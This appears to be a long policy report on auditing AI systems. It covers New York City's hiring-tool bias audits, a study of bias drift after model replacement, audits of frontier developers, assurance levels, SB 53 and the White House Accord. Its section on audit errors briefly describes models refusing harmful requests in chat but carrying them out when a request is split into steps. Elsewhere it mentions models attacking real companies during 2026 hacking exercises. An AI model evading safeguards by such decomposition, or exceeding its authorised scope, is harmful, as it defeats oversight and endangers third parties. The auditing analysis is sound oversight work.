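Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have posted the audit where it was hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that a company sends only after somebody applies.

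Employers have wide discretion to decide that they are not covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, which suggests that the law changed at least one firm's behaviour.

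Later searches found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and by November 2024 had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a researcher who had not saved the old one could not compare the two.

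Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But they also report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

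The interviews are recollections, not a count, but they are consistent with employers' incentives. An employer that publishes an audit with a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. If it hides the audit, it is fined only if the city finds out, and the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that, or about $550,000 over a year. Wright and colleagues note that a federal discrimination case can cost far more. They also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

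The city was unlikely to find out about violations. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible department waited for complaints and did little to look for violations itself. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached that department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

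The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

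### Is the target to blame?

Much of this failure has little to do with the choice to regulate uses, though opponents of that approach could cite all of it as proof that the approach does not work. The city could route calls to the right office and read the audits carefully without amending the law.

Even with better enforcement, the law's loose definition would be a problem. An inspector who finds no audit on a company's website still has to show that the law covers its tool, which depends on how much weight its recruiters gave the score. Wright and colleagues would define covered systems by their purpose, so that the law would apply to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the output. The AI Act's list already works roughly like this. Texas's HB 1709 was too broad and might have covered an employer's social media advertising, while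 New York's Local Law 144 is too narrow and may miss a tool that ranks every applicant.

Legislators also chose not to set a pass mark, and they could add one. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, and a common repository where every employer has to file its audit in the same format. Some legal protection for employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool would also help, because at present publishing one exposes them to lawsuits. A law on models with the same defects would probably have failed too. Few developers would publish much if they could decide for themselves whether their models were dangerous enough to be covered, and if an honest report mainly helped people who wanted to sue them.

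Some of the difficulties come from regulating at the point of use. The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor usually has the model and its training data. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described trouble getting the data they needed. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a software company elsewhere. An audit of real outcomes can find discrimination only after it has happened to real applicants. Test data can help before a tool is first used, but the city has set no standards for such data.

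Even so, the interviews with auditors suggest that the measurement itself works. When someone calculated the figures for a finished tool, they often found a gap, and no test of the underlying language model could have produced those figures.

### When the model changes after the audit

New York treats a bias audit as valid for a year. Facchini tested whether a result lasts that long when the organisation using a model does not control it. He gave a language model a short startup pitch and a profile of the founder, and asked it whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed, so any consistent difference in the answers came from those details.

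The 36 names signalled the founder's sex and one of six origins, such as French, Han Chinese or Roma. Half the profiles listed Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half listed a less prestigious university in the same country. Facchini combined every name with every university and asked each model about each combination 25 times, so each test of a model took 5,400 queries. The tests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 totalled 248,400 queries.

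The first round of testing covered four models. A year later, Facchini could repeat the test by the original route on only one of them.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised in the documentation | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available in September 2026, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None stated | About 3.5 months |
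| Mistral Large (November 2024 version) | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is recorded |

OpenAI and Mistral thus gave half the notice that their documentation led customers to expect. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Anthropic, whose model joined the later rounds, promises 60 days. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and the promises of notice were in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

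One bias, in favor of founders from elite universities, persisted through all these changes. These founders received more money in all 16 tests that used the original pitch, and those tests covered models from five companies. In October 2026 Facchini tried six models on six different pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, since a degree might be useful information to an investor. He used it as a large, steady effect whose changes would be easy to measure.

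The average advantage GPT-4.1 gave to an elite degree fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 in a year, even though Facchini requested the same dated version with the same prompts. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. Together, the changes in the nine effects Facchini measured were larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). But a stricter analysis, which treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the thousands of queries, could not confirm the change in any single effect.

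That is decent evidence that something changed, but not of what changed. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model, such as its infrastructure or safety filters, which Facchini calls version drift. Or it may have put a different model behind the same name, which would be product drift. Facchini cannot tell which happened because the 2025 responses included no record of which model had answered.

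The replacement models differed more clearly. The original DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities slightly more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor gave those it funded only about €9,000 more, but was far more likely to fund them than other founders. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds.

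New York's formula shows how much this could matter. Half the founders in the experiment had elite degrees, so each group's funding rate can be calculated from the overall rate and the gap that Facchini reports. The old DeepSeek model funded 62.3% of elite founders and 55.5% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89. The new one funded 90.7% and 57.2%, a ratio of 0.63. If education were a protected category and the four-fifths rule applied, the old model would have passed and the new one would have failed. A fund audited in September 2025 could have kept citing the old result for months after the model was replaced.

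DeepSeek is the most extreme case. For the other three companies, the difference between the old and new models in the preference for elite universities was not statistically significant after Facchini's strictest correction for multiple comparisons, though each new model's overall pattern of effects differed from that of the one it replaced. Three of the four comparisons are between a 2025 test and a 2026 one, so they cannot separate the change of model from other changes over that year. The study covers one invented task, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Despite these limits, an audit of a retired model does not describe the one that replaced it.

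Perault compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer without regulating how companies make hammers. But a hammer stays the same after the sale, while the retail chain's vendor rents its model from a developer that can replace it at any time.

### Keeping an audit up to date

Facchini first proposes that every response from a model state the version the customer requested, the version that replied and a fingerprint of the configuration. The vendor would keep these records, so an auditor could check whether the tool that rejected somebody in May was the one that passed in February. A customer might easily miss a change of version. Google, for example, has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, a change it announced in a list on its website.

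Recording the model version would not reveal every change in how a system behaves. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about a quarter of the spread of its answers, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini ran only one repeat, so cannot say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. Some companies let customers lock the version they use, but even the firmest such promise, Anthropic's, excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

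Facchini would also require a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. A shutdown notice, an announced redirect or a new fingerprint would each trigger one. The provider would have to announce changes early enough to leave time for the audit. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, but as Facchini reads it, the Act sets no notice period for changes to the model inside such a system. A vendor could try to negotiate one in its contract, though a small vendor may have little bargaining power with a large developer.

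New York's rules are hard to apply to such audits because they normally require data from real applicants, and a new model has not assessed any. A sensible compromise would be to use test CVs on the day of the change and real outcomes a few months later. The vendor could also run the same test CVs every week in case the developer changes something without saying so. With 1,000 CVs for each of two groups, the typical error in the gap between their selection rates is at most about two percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a jump like DeepSeek's, from 7 points to 33, but not a shift of one or two points.

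Another proposal is to audit a whole class of models, for example by testing the same property in all of a provider's successive models. If every model favours elite universities, a regulator can expect the next one to do so too, and can write rules on that assumption. The regulator would learn which bias to look for, but not how large it will be. The DeepSeek models were biased in the same direction, but their ratios were 0.89 and 0.63, so a class audit could not replace a test of the model that a company uses.

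Facchini would make the provider responsible for the model and for what its name refers to, and the organisation that uses the model responsible for relying on an audit that may be out of date. An organisation that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers mostly avoids this problem, because nobody else can change its copy.

### A narrower use: acne prescriptions

A narrower use can be much easier to audit. Suppose a state let a company's software issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software could choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so even a bad choice would do limited harm.

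Physicians could check the AI system's prescriptions less closely as experience accumulated. For the first 100 patients, a physician would have to approve each prescription before it went out. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and later they would check a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, they could be fairly confident that the rate of such mistakes was below 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit would be 0.6%. This is the same 3/p rule that applied to tests of a model, but the data would be better because they would come from real patients like those the software would go on treating. The weekly sample would be weaker, because if the software made a serious mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, physicians checking 20 a week would expect to come across about one a year.

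The physicians reviewing the prescriptions would also have a clearer standard and better evidence than anyone auditing a hiring tool. A dermatologist can look at the same patient information and judge whether the prescription was reasonable, and the patient can report a rash, whereas there is no record of how a rejected job applicant would have performed. However, the review would be an audit in the strict sense only if the physicians were independent of the company.

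Staged review does not solve the problem that Facchini describes. If the company replaced the model after the 600th patient, the record of the first 600 would cover only the old model, and physicians would be checking only a sample of the new model's decisions. To fix this, the review would have to restart from the first stage when the model was replaced.

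## Auditing the company that builds the model

In the acne example, someone at the company decides when to replace the model and whether to tell the physicians. An auditor who examines only the software learns about these decisions late, from their effects. When a law targets the company, the auditor can examine the decisions directly. Most proposals for company audits concern the largest AI developers, because their choices about testing, security and internal use affect every product built on their models.

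### Decisions, security and computing time

Suppose a developer says it never releases a model until its security team has approved the results of hacking tests. An auditor could pick five past releases and ask for each one's release checklist, test results, security team approval, and any messages in which someone asked for an exception. An approval dated two days after the launch would contradict the claim, as would test results from an earlier version of the model.

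Records show that someone gave approval, but not whether that person had time to read the results or felt free to refuse. The auditor therefore interviews staff in several departments and compares their accounts with the written policy. A case from September 2026 suggests what an auditor might find this way. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set off a new round of safety talks. The newspaper saw company emails, which no test of the finished model would have uncovered, indicating that executives had called for faster testing and that it then went ahead without the appropriate security checks.

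To check security, the auditor finds out who can copy the model's weights, reads the access logs, and may hire specialists to try to break in. To check how the company handles incidents, the auditor traces a past one from the first warning to the fix, noting who knew about it and whether anyone confirmed that the fix worked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors account for the company's computing power, because a developer may be training or running models that outsiders don't know about. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 100 days, for a total of 240 million chip-hours. According to the logs, 150 million went to declared training runs and 60 million to serving customers, and the chips were idle or under repair for another 12 million. That leaves 18 million chip-hours, or 7.5%, unexplained. If each chip averages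 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier compute example, the missing hours would be enough to train a model with about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold.

The gap might only reflect poor record-keeping, but the auditor would have to find out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this accounting is technically hard, and that auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to accept the company's figures without verifying them.

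### Certifying a management system

Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies published in 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a standard for auditing whether management processes exist, and reports that both companies' certificates cover model development as well as products.

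Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. An auditor applying the standard to the developer with the hacking tests would check that the developer has a procedure for assessing such risks, that somebody is responsible for the procedure, and that managers review it. In principle, the developer could pass the audit even if its hacking test were easy, or if its rules let the chief executive overrule the security team.

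To verify the developer's specific claim, the auditor would instead have to confirm that the security team approved each release, and rerun some of the hacking tests to see whether the results matched. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion of this kind, in which the auditors have reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one model.

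A bank choosing a supplier may reasonably want the certificate, since it suggests that the supplier deals with problems in an orderly way. The certificate is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a thief could steal the model's weights.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole. They base this on what their paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined, but readers wrongly assume the findings describe the whole company. The paper has several dozen authors from more than twenty organisations, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, who made the case for covering companies instead of models. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

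One such error is portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines only the best-known or best-behaved system. A developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public chatbot. An auditor may correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled while a research model with access to the company's own code has hardly any controls. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released to the public.

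Configuration drift happens when the developer changes the system around the model after the audit, or when the auditor tests a different set-up from the one customers get. The developer might loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to another model at busy times. If the auditor tested a chatbot that could not open web pages and the developer enables browsing a week later, the finding no longer describes the product, even though the model is the same.

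Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software breaks the request into steps and gives them to the model one at a time. An auditor who tests only the model may also overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

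The last of the four errors is a boundary mismatch in security. A developer may protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

These are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from an audit of one product, but weaker reasons to expect a company audit to be accurate, because its auditors also have to sample. If one of a developer's 400 model versions is dangerous and the auditors examine 20 at random, there is a 95% chance that they miss it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state the assumptions used to generalize from the parts the auditors examined to the rest of the company, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important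 assumption stops being true.

### Four levels of assurance

Anyone relying on an audit also needs to know how much work went into it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs below are loose estimates, and the last column shows when Brundage and colleagues expected each level to become practical.

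| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors may still miss | Estimated cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
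| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed compute logs; the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
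| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical inspections at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a particular system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, including by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. A level 2 audit should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying.

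Level 3 should catch most lying. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 for situations where nobody will trust the company at all, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check each other's conclusions. They would offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported undeclared computing power, and would take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

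The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Those companies should be able to afford it. The full duties in California's SB 53 begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fee is 0.2% of that. The company's staff would also have to spend time on interviews and documents, and it would have to let outsiders near some of its most valuable secrets, which it may well mind more than the fee.

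The forecast for level 2 depended on investment in ways to protect those secrets and on standard methods for auditors. It looks too optimistic, at least about standard methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained in November that the White House's agreement with six leading developers did not define who may assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but the agreement does leave these points undefined. In December the same six companies were still only promising to hire external auditors.

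This evidence suggests that level 2 audits had not become normal practice by the middle of the year, though they may have been possible and a developer may have commissioned one privately. Standards are developing faster for businesses that sell AI agents. Desai reports that an American accountants' institute and a firm called AIUC now offer a conventional examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

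### Duties and promises

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights, and how its internal governance ensures this happens. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

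The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A developer that signs its safety chapter has to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on the risks of each model it releases, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. The Code also covers more risks than the American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The two American laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

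Six companies made a set of promises on 29 September 2026 called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general and is President Trump's preferred term for it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. The company sets up controls on its models during training and use, including some to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently. The people in these three layers all report to the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board.

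Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to announce by the same day how they would introduce the technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then as well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

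Some of these duties are much easier to check than others.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What an auditor can settle | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Whether it is public and covers the required topics | Whether it is any good |
| Follow the framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Whether the company kept its specific promises, such as running a named test before each release | Whether it took "appropriate" measures |
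| Report serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act | Whether a report arrived on time | Whether an unreported event was serious enough |
| Report on a model's risks | EU Code | Whether the Commission received the report | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Hire an external auditor | Accord | Whether the company has signed a contract by 31 December | Who qualifies and what they should examine |
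| Set minimum internal standards | Accord | Whether the standards exist by 31 January | How high the minimum should be |
| Convene a board committee | Accord | Whether it met by 31 January | Whether its members are independent |

Most of what an auditor can settle is whether a document exists or an event took place. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment in the Accord with assessments of very different quality, as Desai warns. The duty to follow a published framework is more promising, because a company's specific promises give its auditors a clear standard. But the duty also gives the company a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

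In August 2026 the administration and leading developers agreed on a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders have no clear standard to audit against. They cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether the companies are complying.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

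The direct way to find out would be a compliance review, in which an independent party compares a company's conduct with its framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that these reviews would improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, though they would also cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the company's reputation. It offers companies a minimal option and more ambitious ones for who should carry out the reviews and how much to publish. The paper is a proposal and does not report whether any company has complied.

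Most of the public evidence comes from people scoring what companies disclose. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only public disclosures, so a company that received a zero in that study might still guard its weights carefully without telling anyone how. Researchers faced the same problem with employers that published no audit under New York's hiring law.

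Other scorecards grade how well companies manage risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave no company more than 35% in 2025. If those scores are fair, a company could fully follow its own framework and still manage its risks badly.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. SB 53 does not provide for an independent auditor to decide between the two readings. California's attorney general could bring a case, but the court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

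### Auditing what the staff understand

Even a company that follows its framework may have employees who approve work they do not understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person can do all of this without understanding the result.

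Comprehension audits were proposed in October 2026. Independent auditors based inside the company would follow its research and pick contributions to examine, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution might include the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once. The people responsible for it would explain it to the auditors without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis.

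At least one person would need to understand each important aspect of the work, but different people could cover different aspects. The contributors would need to understand thoroughly the design, how the code behaves and the process they had followed. It would be enough for them to be familiar with the findings and the analysis of results. They would not have to explain what inside the resulting model makes it behave as it does, because often nobody can.

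If the contributors failed, they would have to stop developing that piece of work until they had fixed the problem, and the company would hold back any release that depended on it until then. They could appeal. After repeated failures, their unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw releases that the failures affected. Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no other published scheme that makes further development conditional on proof of human understanding.

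Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that the code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments still. This is suggestive, but comments per line are a crude measure of understanding, and open-source projects may work differently from the large developers. As evidence that the audits would help, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They do not report a trial of the audits themselves.

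The audits would be better at detecting a general decline in understanding than a single disaster. If nobody understands 10% of a company's contributions, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If nobody understands one contribution in a thousand, the chance is 2%. Researchers who learn that an audit is coming might also study their project the evening before. The audit would then not measure what they normally understand, although studying would improve their understanding of the project.

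### Paperwork and its results in other industries

The accounting scholar Michael Power set out the main objection to auditing organisations in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had grown rapidly in Britain. Auditors often cannot judge the quality of an organisation's work directly, so they check its system for controlling quality. The organisation then has a reason to build a system that is easy to audit. It produces policies, forms and minutes, and the auditors approve them. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which reassure people whether or not the work has improved.

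Frontier developers also have an advantage because they write much of the standard they are audited against. A developer could do well in an audit by promising little and thoroughly documenting that it kept those promises.

Governments have tried this approach in other industries, so there is some evidence on how it works. Coglianese and Lazer called it management-based regulation in a 2003 article. The government requires each firm to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, but does not prescribe specific equipment or results. They thought it suited industries in which firms differ a great deal and regulators cannot easily measure outcomes, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. They took their examples from food safety and chemical accidents.

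Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states with management-based rules on toxic chemicals. Factories under these rules cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the effect faded after about six years. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied Australian mining and found that safety systems carefully designed by head offices worked at some mines, but became a ritual of the kind Power described at others, where workers distrusted their managers.

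King and Lenox (2000) studied a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster in India. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than firms that had not joined. At the time the programme had neither outside verification nor serious penalties, and King and Lenox concluded that firms had used membership to hide poor performance.

These results are more encouraging for SB 53 than for the Accord. Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The Accord adds an external auditor, which the chemical programme lacked, but a company that ignores the auditor's findings faces no stated penalty. Management-based rules may also achieve less in AI than Bennear found they did in factories, because progress is harder to measure. The factories had to report how many pounds of each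 chemical they released, so legislators could see whether the plans were working. Nobody has a comparable annual figure for the risk that a developer loses control of its models.

Defenders of company audits reply that without them, some of the most serious risks would go unexamined. A model gives the same answers after a thief has copied its weights, so testing the model would never reveal the theft. Nor would it reveal a secret training run, an employee with too much access, or a manager who overrules the safety team. Brundage and colleagues add that evidence about a company's governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. If several engineers admit in interviews that they cut corners on testing, the auditor has reason to doubt the test results.

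This is a convincing case for examining companies, but not for audits that consist of reading policies. Power's objection is much weaker when the auditor can test a control instead of reading about it. If a developer says nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, the auditor can ask an engineer to attempt it on a day the security team does not expect. If it says it can shut down a misbehaving agent within five minutes, the auditor can ask for a demonstration and time it. The auditor cannot test some important questions this way, such as whether the board would oppose a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model. For those, the auditor has only meeting minutes and interviews, and a company with well-kept minutes will probably look safer than it is.

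## Checking before release or imposing liability afterwards

Directors may approve a dangerous model without asking any questions, and the board minutes may show this only a year too late. A law can try to prevent this by requiring somebody to examine the model before its release, or it can let the company release the model and make it pay for any harm. Lawmakers face the same choice with training data, hiring tools and company security.

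### Six ways to time a rule and a check

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rule timing, the stage that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which somebody checks compliance. A rule can govern the inputs before training, the trained model before deployment, or the outcomes afterwards. The check can happen at the same stage or later, but nobody can check a model before it exists or outcomes before they occur. Six combinations are therefore possible, and the hiring tool could face any of them.

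| The rule governs | Somebody checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Before training | The vendor needs a licence to train the tool and must first show that its data contains no photographs of applicants |
| Inputs | Before deployment | An assessor confirms from the vendor's documents that it trained the tool without photographs |
| Inputs | After deployment | A regulator looks for photographs in the training data only after the tool has rejected most applicants from one ethnic group |
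| The trained model | Before deployment | The vendor cannot sell the tool until it passes a test with pairs of CVs |
| The trained model | After deployment | Older applicants complain, and a court examines whether the tool was a reasonable way to predict job performance |
| Outcomes | After deployment | The retail chain pays a penalty if selection rates for real applicants differ too widely |

Existing laws often mix the two approaches. In an American discrimination case, a gap in outcomes starts the inquiry, but the employer can defend itself by showing a business justification for the policy that caused the gap. The court then has to judge the tool's design. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their data and development before deployment, and lets national authorities evaluate systems already on the market.

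A rule on inputs is usually easy to check but also easy to evade. If the law forbids the vendor to use applicants' ages, the tool may infer them from graduation dates. An outcome rule would catch that, but it could also penalise the chain for something outside its control, such as who applied. Gillis and colleagues see the most promise in rules on the trained model, because these apply to what the firm itself decided. Such rules suit algorithms particularly well because an algorithm, unlike a human recruiter, can be tested on thousands of cases before it is used.

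Development and deployment are not always clearly separate, as Gillis and colleagues acknowledge, because developers first try out their systems on a small scale. In the 2026 hacking exercises, models attacked real companies while the testers thought they were only running tests.

### A lender and its regulator

In the formal model that Gillis and colleagues use to compare these options, a lender trains on past repayment data, which gives a signal, τ, about the future economy. The lender then chooses a lending rule, f. The eventual state of the economy, θ, determines the lender's profit, Π, and the regulator's score, U, which reflects wider aims such as protecting borrowers who could not repay. Without regulation, the lender chooses the f with the highest expected profit given the signal, E[Π | τ].

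A rule on inputs limits f to a fixed set that the regulator chooses before anyone sees the data. A rule on the trained model limits f to a set that can depend on τ, so the regulator can allow a lending rule when the data supports it and forbid it otherwise. Under an outcome rule, the regulator disregards f and punishes the lender if the results in state θ are unacceptable.

The model assumes that both sides know the probability of each combination of signal and state, and that the regulator commits to its policy in advance. Inspecting a trained model costs the regulator c, whether before or after deployment. In the worked example, the other checks are free.

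In that example, the signal is encouraging three quarters of the time, and good times follow in two thirds of those cases. Otherwise the signal is discouraging, and bad times always follow. The lender has two serious options.

| Lending rule | Lender's profit in good times | Lender's profit in bad times | Regulator's score in good times | Regulator's score in bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (lends to many people) | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
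| Conservative (lends only to very safe borrowers) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lender always earns more from the risky rule. After an encouraging signal, the regulator also prefers the risky rule, because its expected score is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−1) = 3, against 2 for the conservative rule. After a discouraging signal, the regulator prefers the conservative rule, which scores 2 against −1 for the risky rule. Gillis and colleagues work out what happens under five regimes.

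| Regime | What the lender does | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always uses the risky rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky rule | Always uses the conservative rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Harsh penalty after a bad outcome (profit becomes −6) | Always uses the conservative rule | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection of every model before deployment | Follows the signal, as the regulator wants | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
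| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Follows the signal, as the regulator wants | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

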